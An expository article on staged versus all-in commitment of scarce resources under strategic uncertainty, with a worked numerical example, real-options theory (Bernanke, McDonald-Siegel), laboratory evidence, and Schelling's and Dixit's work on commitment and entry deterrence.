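# Staged Versus All-In Commitment of Scarce Resources Under Strategic Uncertainty

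## The choice and a worked example

Staged versus all-in commitment is a problem in decision theory and game theory. An actor has a limited stock of some resource, such as money or troops, and a course of action that may not pay off. It can commit the whole stock at once, or commit part of it, see what happens, and then decide about the rest. The result depends on what somebody else does, which the actor does not know in advance. A firm faces this choice when it enters a market where the incumbent may start a price war. An AI developer faces it when deciding whether to release a new capability to everyone or to a few hundred testers first, without knowing how attackers and competitors will react.

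A small trial is a sensible first step when the unknown is a fact of nature, provided that the trial uses few resources and yields useful information. An opponent is harder to learn about because it watches what the actor does, and it may respond differently to a fifth of the actor's resources than to all of them. A cautious first step can therefore change the response the actor hoped to learn about.

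The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of the Spanish conqueror Cortez, who landed in Mexico with a small force and burned his ships in view of the Aztecs. His soldiers could no longer retreat. In this account, the Aztecs reasoned that a commander who destroyed his own means of escape must have good grounds for confidence, and they withdrew into the hills. If Cortez had instead sent a tenth of his men ashore and kept the fleet ready to sail, he would have risked far less and learned something about Aztec strength, but the Aztecs might have fought him.

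All-in commitment means putting the whole available resource into one course of action at once. A stage is a partial commitment after which the actor can still stop, at some loss. The pilot is the first and smallest stage, which the actor runs partly to learn. A gate is the point between stages at which the actor decides whether to continue, together with the conditions it has set for continuing. An action is irreversible to the degree that the actor cannot undo it without loss. For example, a firm can resell a delivery van for much of what it paid, but it cannot recover any of the money it spent on an advertising campaign.

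The choice involves a tradeoff between option value and commitment value. Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until the actor knows more. Commitment value is the benefit an actor gains when an opponent sees that the actor cannot turn back and responds differently. Making retreat easier tends to raise option value and lower commitment value. Cortez's ships had option value because he could still retreat in them, and he could gain the commitment value only by destroying them.

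### Uncertainty about nature and uncertainty about an opponent

Strategic uncertainty means not knowing what another decision-maker will do. In *Strategic uncertainty and equilibrium concepts*, Hirshleifer and Riley (2012) distinguish it from "event uncertainty", which concerns the state of the world. Under strategic uncertainty, A's best choice depends on B's, and B's on A's.

A puzzle about three bridges, also from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference. A traveller has to cross a river. The first bridge is safe, falling rocks kill one traveller in ten on the second, and cobras kill one in five on the third. With nobody else involved, the traveller simply takes the safe bridge or, if it lies a day's hike upstream, weighs the hike against a 10% chance of death. Watching the rocks for longer will improve the estimate of that risk without affecting how often they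 fall.

In another version, the traveller is a fugitive, and an armed pursuer on the far bank can wait at one bridge and will shoot him if he picks it. The safe bridge is the obvious choice, so she will expect him there. That makes the rocks look better, but she can work that out as well, which makes the cobras look better, and so on. This reasoning goes in a circle, and learning more about the rocks or cobras won't resolve it.

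The solution is to choose a bridge at random, in proportions that leave the pursuer with no reason to prefer one bridge to another. For a fugitive who cares only about getting across alive, those proportions are roughly 30% for the safe bridge, 33% for the rocks and 37% for the cobras. He then survives about six times in ten, wherever she waits. The most dangerous bridge gets the most use because the pursuer has least reason to guard it. Ranking the bridges by danger was enough for the lone traveller, but it would not lead the fugitive to this answer.

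Some philosophers deny that facing an opponent requires a special kind of reasoning. Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), holds that the acts of other agents are, like natural disasters, "just facts about an uncertain world". On this view, an actor should form probabilistic beliefs about the opponent and choose the action with the highest expected utility. This seems workable, but if the opponent's behaviour depends on what the actor does, the actor needs a separate probability of resistance for each action it might take. To estimate these probabilities, it has to think about what the opponent wants and what the opponent will see.

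### Responses, equilibria and the order of moves

A best response is the strategy that serves a player best, given the others' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, that are all best responses to each other. Roger Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual reason for taking the idea seriously. If everyone believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so the players could not all go on believing it.

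In one of Myerson's examples, two players stand near an asset worth 99, and each must either claim it or defer. A lone claimant gets the 99. If both claim, they fight and each loses 1. A player who defers gets nothing. The best response to a claim is to defer, since 0 beats −1, and the best response to deferring is to claim. So there are two equilibria in which one player claims and the other defers. In a third, each player claims 99% of the time and gains nothing on average. The payoffs do not determine which equilibrium will occur, but Myerson argues that custom can, for instance through a shared understanding of who owns what.

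The order of moves can also settle the outcome. Suppose player 1 acts first and player 2 sees the move before acting. Backward induction solves such a game by starting with the last decision, working out what that player will do in each case, and then stepping back to the decision before it. If player 1 claims the asset, player 2 gets −1 by claiming too and 0 by deferring, so player 2 defers. If player 1 doesn't claim it, player 2 takes it. Player 1 therefore gets 99 by claiming and nothing otherwise, so player 1 claims. Game theorists call the player who commits first the leader and the player who responds after seeing that commitment the follower.

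The leader has an advantage in this game only if the follower sees the move and the leader is unable, or at least unwilling, to take it back. The University of Chicago's *game theory key terms* defines commitment as the ability to choose and stick with an action "that might later be costly". If player 2 thought that player 1 would drop the claim at the first sign of a fight, player 2 would claim as well.

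Moving first does not always change the outcome, either. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyzes two versions of the game, and both suspects confess whether they choose at the same time or the second chooses after seeing what the first has done. An opponent whose best action is the same in every case will take that action however the actor commits.

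### The running example

An actor has 100 units of a resource. If it commits all of them at once, it nets +80 when the opponent gives way and −60 when the opponent resists. The actor puts the chance of resistance at 0.4. The expected value of going all in is

0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × (−60) = 48 − 24 = 24.

Doing nothing is worth 0, so if the only choice were all or nothing, the actor should commit.

The actor can also run a pilot with 20 of the 100 units, which reveals how the opponent responds. If it stops there, it loses 12 units, or three fifths of its stake, the same share that an all-in commitment loses when it meets resistance. If it continues, it ends up 10 units worse off than if it had committed everything at the start, because it has lost time and paid some costs twice. Its payoff is then +70 if the opponent gives way and −70 if the opponent resists.

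Backward induction deals with this quickly. At the gate the actor already knows the response. If the opponent has given way, going on yields +70 and stopping yields −12, so the actor goes on. If the opponent has resisted, going on yields −70 and stopping still yields −12, so the actor stops. Stepping back to the start, the expected value of the staged plan is

0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × (−12) = 42 − 4.8 = 37.2.

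| Plan | Opponent gives way (0.6) | Opponent resists (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in at once | +80 | −60 | 24 |
| Pilot, then go on only if the opponent gives way | +70 | −12 | 37.2 |
| Pilot, then go on regardless | +70 | −70 | 14 |

The staged plan's average payoff is 13.2 units higher than the all-in plan's. Staging yields 10 units less in the likelier case, which lowers the average by 6, and 48 units more in the other case, which raises it by 19.2. The bottom row of the table shows an actor that runs the pilot and then continues whatever it finds. It gets 14, which is 10 less than if it had skipped the pilot. In this example, the gain from staging comes entirely from learning the response in time and being willing to stop.

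Expected value is the right criterion for an actor that can absorb a loss of 60 and expects to face many choices of this kind. An actor that such a loss would ruin has a further reason to commit resources in stages that these figures do not include.

Two traditions address this problem. Economists who study investment under uncertainty ask how much flexibility is worth to an investor who cannot get its money back, and they find that the investor should often wait for prospects that are better than break-even. The theory of strategic moves, which owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), concerns actors who gain by publicly and irreversibly giving up their freedom of choice.

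Research that combines the two goes back to the early 1990s. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues, 2010) surveys it and begins by distinguishing three kinds of model. Static models value a project as a fixed stream of expected returns. In dynamic models, the manager can respond as events unfold. In game-theoretic models, the manager and rivals can also respond to each other. The figure of 24 is a static valuation and 37.2 is a dynamic one, so neither accounts for an opponent who reacts to the actor's choice of plan.

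### What the calculation takes for granted

The 13.2 rests on four assumptions about other players, and most of them flatter the pilot.

The calculation uses the same 0.4 for both plans, so it assumes that the opponent's response does not depend on the mode of commitment. This is reasonable if the opponent is already either stubborn or weak and the actor does not know which. The pilot then reveals how the opponent will respond, and an irrevocable commitment would not change that response. But the opponent may instead be undecided and waiting to see what the actor does. An undecided opponent that would fight 20 units might give way to 100 that cannot be withdrawn, in which case the all-in row of the table needs a lower chance of resistance than the staged rows.

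The effect can also run the other way. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues describe a model by Smit and Trigeorgis in which a firm can make an early strategic investment before competing with a rival. The model covers four combinations of investment type and rival's reaction. The firm did better to invest in the two where the rival's reaction favoured it, and to hold back in the two where the reaction hurt it.

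The example also has only one opponent, and the +70 remains available while the actor runs its pilot and considers the result. In many real contests, someone else wants the same prize, and a pilot gives that rival time to pre-empt the actor by taking it first. The actor may then learn too late to benefit that the opponent would have given way.

A pilot can also warn the opponent. The figures assume that it doesn't, so an opponent that gives way to the first 20 units is no better prepared when the other 80 arrive. But an incumbent that sees a newcomer open in a single city may be unable to respond that month, and may still have cut its prices everywhere by the time the newcomer decides whether to expand.

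Finally, the calculation assumes that the opponent's response to the pilot reflects its true strength. An opponent that understands the actor's plan has reason to fake that response. A weak opponent can resist the pilot fiercely, knowing that the actor will then withdraw with a loss of 12. A strong opponent that wants the actor to commit everything and lose can give way at first and resist later. In that case, the actor passes the gate because of a false reading and ends at −70, which is 10 worse than the worst outcome of going all in.

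## How much a reversible first stage is worth

Suppose the opponent in the running example has already decided whether to resist, and nothing about how the actor commits will change that decision. The actor doesn't know what the decision is, but can treat it much as the lone traveller treated the falling rocks. Economists have a well-developed theory of this case because investors face it whenever demand or prices are uncertain.

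### Loss avoided and the cost of delay

The pilot's advantage of 13.2 is the average loss it avoids when the opponent resists, 0.4 × 48 = 19.2, minus the average loss from delay when the opponent gives way, 0.6 × 10 = 6. Staging remains the better plan until the loss from delay rises from 10 to 32 units, two fifths of the +80 payoff, because 0.6 × 32 = 19.2. At that point both plans average 24.

The decision also depends on the chance of resistance. With the other figures unchanged, the actor should skip the pilot if that chance is below about 17%, because the expected loss it could avoid is too small. Above 57%, an all-in commitment loses money on average, but the staged plan is still better than doing nothing until the chance reaches 85%.

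Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) turned this comparison into a general rule. An investor should commit to an irreversible project now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that new information will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the mistake's expected size. In the running example, the cost of delay is 6 and the expected loss from a mistake is 0.4 × 48 = 19.2, so the actor should wait.

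Only the possibility of bad news, therefore, gives a reason to wait. Suppose that success paid 800 instead of 80 and that delay still cost 10. The all-in plan would average 456 and the staged plan 469.2, so the gap would still be 13.2. The size of the prize doesn't affect the gap because the actor collects it under either plan. Bernanke concludes that a project's expected net value is a poor guide to when to commit. An actor may be right to start a barely profitable project today and to delay a hugely profitable one.

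In practice, an actor usually loses more by waiting when the prize is larger. In the running example, the actor loses an eighth of the prize by waiting. If that proportion held for prizes of any size, the loss would reach 32 at a prize of 256, and the actor should go all in for any larger prize. A large prize can therefore justify early commitment, but only because it increases the loss from waiting.

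An investor may also wait to avoid choosing the less profitable of two good investments. Bernanke describes an economy that imports energy, just after the exporters have formed a cartel that may or may not last. Investors can build machines that use a lot of energy, which earn the most if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving machines, which earn a middling return in either case. Both kinds make money and idle funds earn nothing, but even investors with no aversion to risk may leave their funds idle for a while, because they will soon have a better idea of which machine to build. If the cartel survives, it looks more permanent each year, and eventually the investors put everything they have saved into energy-saving machines at once.

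### The irreversibility effect

The same idea appeared earlier in environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers activities whose environmental costs are uncertain and permanent. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates their model in two periods. Planners can permanently develop a tract of land now or preserve it. If they preserve it, they learn before the second period how much each use is worth and can then choose again.

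Planners who expect to learn can count on making the better choice in each case. Planners who ignore this possibility replace the uncertain benefits with their averages and pick the use with the higher average. If P is the later benefit of preserving the land and D the later benefit of developing it, the difference between the two valuations is

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]),

where E means the expected value. This difference is never negative, since choosing case by case cannot do worse on average than choosing one use for every case. It is the option value of preserving the land, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

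The running example has the same structure. An actor that has begun the pilot and will learn the opponent's response averages 37.2. If the actor learned nothing from the pilot, its best choice would be to continue, which averages 14, since stopping loses 12. Learning is therefore worth 37.2 − 14 = 23.2 to an actor already in the pilot. But a pilot without learning would leave the actor 10 units worse off than going all in, so the pilot's net advantage over going all in is 23.2 − 10 = 13.2, as before.

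Economists call both figures "option value". As Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning to someone who has already held back, here 23.2. The investment literature uses the net value of holding back when the actor will learn, here 13.2. An actor choosing between plans needs the net figure.

Claude Henry published a similar result in 1974 and called it the "irreversibility effect". The prospect of learning makes an actor less willing to take a step it cannot undo. In the running example, an actor would run the pilot if it expected to learn from it, and would otherwise go all in, for 24 instead of 14. Immediate commitment can still be the better choice when delay would lose enough value.

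### What the actor can learn, and how

According to an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, irreversibility and uncertainty justify delay only if there is also an opportunity to learn more. If the actor will know no more next year, it might as well decide now.

An actor can learn more from a reversible first stage when it has less evidence to begin with. Bernanke models an investor's beliefs as an urn of white and black marbles, in which the share of white marbles is the estimated chance of a good outcome. Each new observation adds one marble. Suppose two actors both put the chance that an opponent will give way at 0.6, one based on 10 earlier cases and the other on 1,000. One more success raises the first actor's estimate to 0.64 and leaves the second's at 0.60. The first actor has much more to gain from another trial, and in Bernanke's model it should make a smaller irreversible investment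 in the meantime.

A pilot's result can also be misleading. If the pilot identifies the opponent's response correctly with probability a, whatever that response is, and the actor follows the result, the staged plan averages 72.4a − 35.2. This matches the all-in average of 24 when a is about 0.82. In this example, if the pilot is right four times in five, the actor would do slightly better to skip it and commit everything.

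Bernanke's investors learn just by waiting, but an actor facing an opponent often can't, because the opponent has nothing to respond to until the actor does something. *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management* (Trigeorgis and Reuer, 2017) gives the example of a firm that finds out whether a new market will accept its product by selling there on a small scale. Similarly, a developer that keeps an AI model entirely to itself will learn little about how outsiders would misuse it. In such cases the actor has to run a pilot to get the information, so the useful comparison is between a small commitment and a large one.

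### How far above break-even to wait

The running example has one gate and one piece of news, but in many investments news keeps arriving, and the actor has to decide how good the prospects must become before it commits. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, begin with a government considering a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can put off building the canal, but it can't restore the ecology after building it. They conclude that it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a certain margin, and they derive a formula for the margin.

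In their basic model, an investor can pay a fixed cost C at any time to obtain a project worth V. The value V changes continually by random percentages, with a constant average growth rate and a constant spread. The best policy is to wait until V reaches

V* = (1 + w) × C, where w = 1/(β − 1).

The number w is the margin above break-even, and β depends on how the project's value changes over time and how heavily the investor discounts the future.

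The derivation starts with an arbitrary trigger value. When V reaches the trigger, the investor receives the trigger value minus C. That may take a long time, or never happen, so the investor has to discount the payoff. For a project worth V₀ today, the average discount factor is (V₀/trigger)^β. A higher trigger thus brings a larger payoff and a heavier discount, and the best trigger is the one that maximizes

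(trigger − C) × (V₀/trigger)^β.

Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth exactly 100 today, with β = 3. A trigger of 120 gives 20 × 0.579 = 11.6, a trigger of 150 gives 50 × 0.296 = 14.8, and a trigger of 200 gives 100 × 0.125 = 12.5. The best trigger is 150, which matches the rule, since w = 1/(3 − 1) = 0.5. An investor who had to decide today would gain nothing from this project, so the entire 14.8 comes from the right to wait.

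The formula for β is

β = 1/2 − α/σ² + √[(α/σ² − 1/2)² + 2ρ/σ²].

Here α is the expected growth rate of the project's value, σ is its volatility (the standard deviation of the growth rate over a year), and ρ is the investor's discount rate. The discount rate must exceed the growth rate, because otherwise waiting longer would always be better. Faster growth and higher volatility lower β, which raises the threshold. A higher discount rate raises β and lowers the threshold, because an impatient investor gives up more by waiting.

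Suppose the discount rate is 6% a year, the project has no expected growth, and its volatility is about 14%, so that σ² = 0.02. Then 2ρ/σ² = 6 and β = 0.5 + √6.25 = 3. The investor should wait until a project that costs 100 is worth 150. If volatility rises to about 21%, 2ρ/σ² falls to about 2.81 and β to 2.25. Then w = 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the investor should wait until the project is worth 180. Keeping volatility at 14% and adding expected growth of 1.4% a year would have the same effect.

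These are large margins for ordinary levels of uncertainty. If σ² equals the discount rate and the project has no expected growth, β is 2, and the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. In their example, McDonald and Siegel use 0.02 for both, half the σ² of 0.04 they give for the stock market. Even if the project's value is likely to fall by a quarter over the next year, it can be right to wait for a margin of up to 20%.

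In the running example, the all-in commitment uses 100 units and returns 124 on average, well short of 150. The comparison is loose because the formula assumes a steady flow of news and no pilot, but under both calculations a favourable average is not enough to justify committing everything immediately. The same is true of projects that take time to build. Majd and Pindyck (1987), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, find that with moderate uncertainty about the finished project's value, a simple comparison of expected benefits and costs can lead to "gross over-investment".

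The opportunity may also disappear while the investor waits. McDonald and Siegel show that a constant risk of losing it has the same effect as adding that risk to the discount rate. With a 10% chance of losing the project each year, the discount rate in the first example rises from 6% to 16%, β rises to about 4.5, and the threshold falls from 150 to about 128. This assumes the loss is random, so a different calculation is needed when a rival chooses when to act.

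### When better information calls for a larger first step

An actor that will learn more later should not necessarily commit less now. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, tested whether it should in several models. He calls one source of information better than another if every decision-maker would be at least as well off using it as using the other.

When an irreversible choice is all-or-nothing, the prospect of better information can only favour keeping the choice open. A similar result also holds in a model where planners can pave over farmland for highways in two periods but can never turn the highways back into farms. The more the planners will learn before the second period, the less they pave in the first.

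It fails in two of his other models. In one, people decide how much of their wealth to spend now and how much to save for an investment with an uncertain return. Better information will help them use their savings well, which is a reason to save more. It also leaves them better off in the future for any given amount of savings, which is a reason to spend more today. Which effect is larger depends on their attitude to risk.

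In the other, a firm must order machinery before it learns much about the price of its product but can hire workers once it knows more. If workers can easily replace machines, the firm can order few machines and adjust its workforce later. If they can't, a firm with few machines has no way to exploit a high price, and better information can lead it to order more at the start.

A pilot can be too small to be of much use. An actor that commits 20 of the 100 units it needs may learn that the opponent will give way, but it gains little from knowing this if it then takes two years to assemble the other 80.

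Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the exceptions are rarer than Epstein's work suggests. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because they define the irreversibility effect as a move towards whichever first step leaves the most freedom later, which need not be the smallest. On that definition, they find that the effect holds in Epstein's example of the firm. They accept two exceptions, which they consider special and probably unimportant in practice. Their definition seems a reasonable way to rescue the principle, but it changes the advice. The actor should look for the first step that leaves it best able to respond to what it learns, without assuming that a smaller step is always more flexible.

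### Grading reversibility

Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time only runs forwards. For an actor considering a pilot, the useful measure is how much worse off it would be after withdrawing than if it had never started.

Resale value is the easiest part to estimate. In the running example, an actor that meets resistance recovers 40% of what it has committed, under either plan. The table varies that share and holds everything else constant.

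| Share recovered on withdrawal | All in at once | Pilot first | Gain from staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 34 | 26 |
| 40% | 24 | 37.2 | 13.2 |
| 70% | 36 | 39.6 | 3.6 |
| 81% | 40.5 | 40.5 | 0 |
| 100% | 48 | 42 | −6 |

Once the actor can recover about 81% of its stake, all-in commitment becomes the better choice, because it is easy to reverse and a pilot mostly wastes time. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* (Davis and Cairns, 2015) examines investments ranging from completely irreversible to completely reversible. When an investment is completely reversible, an investor should go ahead as soon as the project's current earnings cover the cost of tying up the money, and uncertainty about the future doesn't affect the timing.

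What matters is the resale price the actor would get after bad news, which may be far below today's. Bernanke points out that a second-hand market offers little protection when everyone agrees on what counts as bad news, because the price will already reflect it. An airline that leaves a route because people have stopped flying will find few buyers for its planes. If a stronger competitor drove it out, the planes are still useful to others, perhaps including that competitor. Resources may therefore keep more of their value when an actor loses to an opponent than when demand collapses generally.

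A gap between buying and selling prices also makes actors slow to leave. Abel and Eberly's *A Unified Model of Investment Under Uncertainty* shows that such a gap creates a range of values in which a firm neither invests nor sells. For example, if a van costs 30,000 new and sells for 20,000 used, a firm that values it at 25,000 wouldn't buy one but would keep one it already had.

Exit costs, including severance pay, penalties for breaking contracts and the cost of restoring a site, add to the resale loss. Some effects continue after the actor has withdrawn because of what others have learned or built. A firm can take a new product off the market, but competitors who have taken it apart still know how it works, and customers may have reorganized their work around it. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* suggests judging such effects by how far they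 would fade once the actor stopped and how far the actor could reverse them.

In the running example, stopping after the pilot costs 12 units. Staging would remain the better plan until that cost reached 45 units, since 0.4 × (60 − 45) = 6, the average cost of delay. The actor can therefore accept up to 33 more units of exit costs and lasting effects from the pilot, not counting any that an all-in commitment would also cause. An actor that counts only the resale loss may think stopping is inexpensive when these other costs have already used up most of the 33 units.

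### What people and firms do

Few people could work out β, but they might still learn roughly how long to wait. *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2007) tested this with 69 undergraduates, who each played 80 rounds for money. In each round, a student watched a project's value start at its cost and then move up and down on a screen. Clicking a button earned the student the current value minus the cost. The round could end at any moment, and a student who hadn't clicked by then earned nothing.

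Each student played under one of four conditions, which differed in the size of the movements, the chance of an upward one, and the risk that the round would end. The best margin above cost was 18% in the first condition, about 50% in the next two and 80% in the last. The 50% and 80% margins correspond closely to the worked values of β above, 3 and 2.25 respectively. More than half of the rounds ended before the student had invested, and in these the student tended to be waiting for a higher margin. The researchers therefore used a statistical method that corrects for the missing decisions.

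| Condition | Best margin | Average margin | Rounds 1–20 | Rounds 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Medium A | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Medium B | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| High | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The students waited longer when movements were larger and when the round was less likely to end, but they adjusted only about two thirds as much as they should have. Outside the Low condition, they usually invested too early. They improved with practice, and in the last 20 rounds the average in the High condition was almost exactly right, while the Medium groups were still a fifth to a quarter short. However, the spread between individuals in the High condition roughly quadrupled over the session, with some students waiting far too long and others not nearly long enough.

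Oprea and colleagues found that after investing too early, the students held out for more in the next round, and after missing a profitable opportunity, they settled for less. They seemed to react more strongly to missed opportunities, although the difference was not statistically significant. In simulations, this imbalance brought players closer to the best margin than equal reactions did, except in the Low condition.

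The results are encouraging about people's ability to learn, but the students had advantages that most decision-makers lack. They attempted the same problem 80 times and could keep watching the value after they invested, so they saw what they would have earned by waiting. A government that builds a canal never finds out what it would have learned by waiting another five years. The students also faced no opponent and never had to bring themselves to stop a project already under way.

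The evidence on firms is thinner. Oprea and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 30% of large corporations said they use the theory. Firms may still behave roughly as it recommends without doing the calculations, and some evidence from mining supports this. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares the capacity decisions of Canadian copper mines with the copper prices at which they should invest under the theory, and finds that the theory explains both the size and the timing of the investments well. Copper is a favourable case, though, because firms can estimate volatility from its long history of public prices.

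Trigeorgis and Reuer's review of the research lists several features of real projects that complicate formal models. Different kinds of uncertainty affect the same project, and managers may not notice that an early investment has opened up a later one. The option to wait often has no fixed expiry date, and it may end without warning when a competitor enters the market.

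## When a binding commitment changes the opponent's response

Up to now, the opponent in the running example has resisted with probability 0.4 under either plan. If it is still undecided, an all-in commitment may lower that chance to some smaller number r. The all-in plan then averages

80(1 − r) − 60r = 80 − 140r.

The staged plan still averages 37.2, because a pilot leaves the chance of resistance at 0.4. All-in commitment becomes the better plan if it lowers that chance, r, below about 0.31. At r = 0.1 it averages 66, compared with 24 at r = 0.4. The difference of 42 is the commitment value, about three times the 13.2 that staging gains over all-in commitment when commitment doesn't affect the opponent.

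Whether such a fall is plausible depends on who is likely to resist. Suppose that 10% of opponents would always resist, 60% would always give way, and 30% would resist only an actor that might still turn back. A commitment can influence only the last group, and it does better than the pilot only if it convinces about a third of them.

### How fewer options can help

An extra option can hurt an actor that faces an opponent, because the opponent may act on the expectation that the actor will use it. Without an opponent, an extra option never hurts, since the actor can ignore it.

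Schelling gives the example of a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The seller knows this, so she has no reason to believe him when he says he will pay no more than $16,000. He then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at any higher price would now lose him at least $1,000, so he would walk away. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, she sells, and the buyer has gained up to $4,000 by making some of his own options worse.

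The bet works only if the penalty is large enough. With a penalty of $3,000, the buyer would still rather buy at $16,900 and pay the penalty than lose the house, so the seller could hold out for that price. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes a firm commitment as a penalty that an actor voluntarily, irreversibly and visibly attaches to every action except the promised one. A penalty too small to change what the actor would do is just a loss. Myerson notes that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed much of modern game theory, credited Schelling with first pointing out the importance of being able to commit.

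### Irreversible, credible and seen

The seller can try to undo even the bet by offering the third party a small sum to cancel it and threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party would get nothing from the bet if the sale went through at that price, so it would gain by accepting the offer. The buyer is safer if the third party is hard to reach or if the buyer has made bets with many people.

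An investment is also reversible while it is incomplete. Dewit and Leahy (2006), in *Investment timing under uncertainty in oligopoly*, cite a case from the bulk chemical industry, where plants take a long time to build. Du Pont moved first by starting an expansion, but it was not yet committed. Its rival Kerr-McGee announced investment plans before the expansion was finished, and Du Pont revised its own plans.

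An actor can make a commitment credible by removing the option to back out, as a driver does by approaching a junction too fast to stop. It can also hand the decision to someone who has a reason to follow through. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. Union leaders sometimes persuade their members that management can afford a $2 raise, so that the leaders would lose their positions if they settled for $1.60.

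The opponent also has to learn of the commitment in time. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter, where an offer becomes binding as soon as its author signs it. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, leaving both bound to incompatible offers, so there is no sale. A person who is known to be out of reach has an advantage, because the other cannot deter that person from signing by sending a letter.

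The running example has a problem under these conditions. Its loss of 60 assumes that an actor who meets resistance withdraws and recovers 40 of its 100 units. An opponent that expects this withdrawal has a reason to resist, just as it would with a pilot. To make its commitment convincing, the actor may also have to give up the 40 units of resale value, for instance by building equipment that nobody else can use. The all-in plan then averages 80 − 180r and is justified only if r falls below about 0.24. If r falls to 0.1, the plan averages 62, which is 4 less than with the resale value, because the actor would need that value only one time in ten.

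A commitment that fails to influence the opponent leaves the actor worse off than necessary. Schelling applies this to threats, which commit the actor to a reaction, whereas an ordinary commitment fixes an action. The harm that carrying out a threat would do to the person who made it does not matter if the threat is certain to work, but it does if the opponent might misunderstand or act irrationally. A threat may then be wise for one player and unwise for another, even if both can make it equally firm.

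### Leading in a market

The standard example of the value of commitment is a market in which two firms choose how much to produce. Let the price be 120 − Q, where Q is their total output, and let production cost nothing. If one firm expects the other to produce q, its best response is to produce (120 − q)/2.

When the firms choose at the same time, each produces 40. The price is 40 and each earns 1,600. If one firm can commit to its output first, it does best to produce 60. The other firm's best response is 30, so the price falls to 30. The leader earns 1,800 and the follower 900.

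As in the earlier contest over an asset, the leader benefits only because it cannot reverse its commitment. Once the follower has chosen an output of 30, the leader would prefer to cut its output to 45, which would raise the price to 45 and the leader's profit to 2,025.

Now suppose demand is uncertain, so the intercept in the price formula is 60 or 180 with equal chance, instead of 120. A leader has to commit to its output before anyone knows which, while the follower chooses after finding out. If both firms wait, they learn the intercept and then choose their outputs at the same time.

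| Intercept | Leader committed to 60 | Its follower | Each firm if both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| 180 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Average | 1,800 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

The leader's best commitment is still 60 units, which still earns 1,800 on average, but a firm that waits earns an average of 2,000. With low demand, the leader's 60 units fill the whole market and the price falls to zero, while firms that have waited cut their output to 20 each. With high demand, waiting does not reduce profit in this example, because firms that have waited also produce 60 each.

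More generally, the leader's average profit does not depend on how much demand varies, as long as the follower's best output is never negative. A firm that waits earns 1,600 + σ²/9 on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the intercept. The two profits are equal when σ² = 1,800, so commitment is better only when the standard deviation is below about 42, or roughly a third of the average intercept. In the example the standard deviation is 60, so waiting is better.

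Smit and Trigeorgis explain in *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value of Technology Investments* that Spencer and Brander (1992) modelled a firm that either leads or waits and then competes with its rival as an equal. McGahan (1993) studied the same choice in compact discs. Philips could have built a large plant early to discourage Sony and others from building theirs, but it did not know whether consumers would accept the format. McGahan calculated how likely acceptance had to be for building early to be better than waiting. In Dewit and Leahy's model, firms invest to lower their production costs while demand is uncertain, and they prefer to wait when the variance is above a certain level. The 2,000 in the table is based on the assumption that the rival also waits, which the next section relaxes.

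### Capacity that keeps a rival out

When an established firm holds capacity to keep a newcomer out of its market, only the capacity it would actually use after entry has a deterrent effect, because the newcomer can work out how much that is. One idea was that the firm could hold idle capacity and threaten to flood the market if anyone entered. According to the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Avinash Dixit showed that this result relied on an equilibrium that was not subgame-perfect, meaning it included a threat the firm would not want to carry out.

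*The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit 1979, published in its final form in 1980) models how an established firm's earlier decisions affect what a newcomer expects. Capacity can deter entry because the firm has already paid for it. If a unit of capacity costs 1 and a unit of output costs another 1, a firm with spare capacity pays 1 to produce one more unit, while a firm without it pays 2. The firm with spare capacity will therefore produce more if a rival enters, so the newcomer has good reason to expect stronger competition.

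Maskin (1999), in *Uncertainty and entry deterrence*, gives an example, shown here with his quantities multiplied by 100. The price is 3 − Q/100, the costs are those just described, and a newcomer has to build at least 20 units of capacity. If the established firm builds 80, entry would bring total output to 100 and the price to 2, which leaves the newcomer with no profit. The established firm would use all 80 if the newcomer entered, so the newcomer stays out and the established firm earns 16. Deterrence is worthwhile because if the established firm lets the newcomer in, its best capacity is 50 and it earns 12.5.

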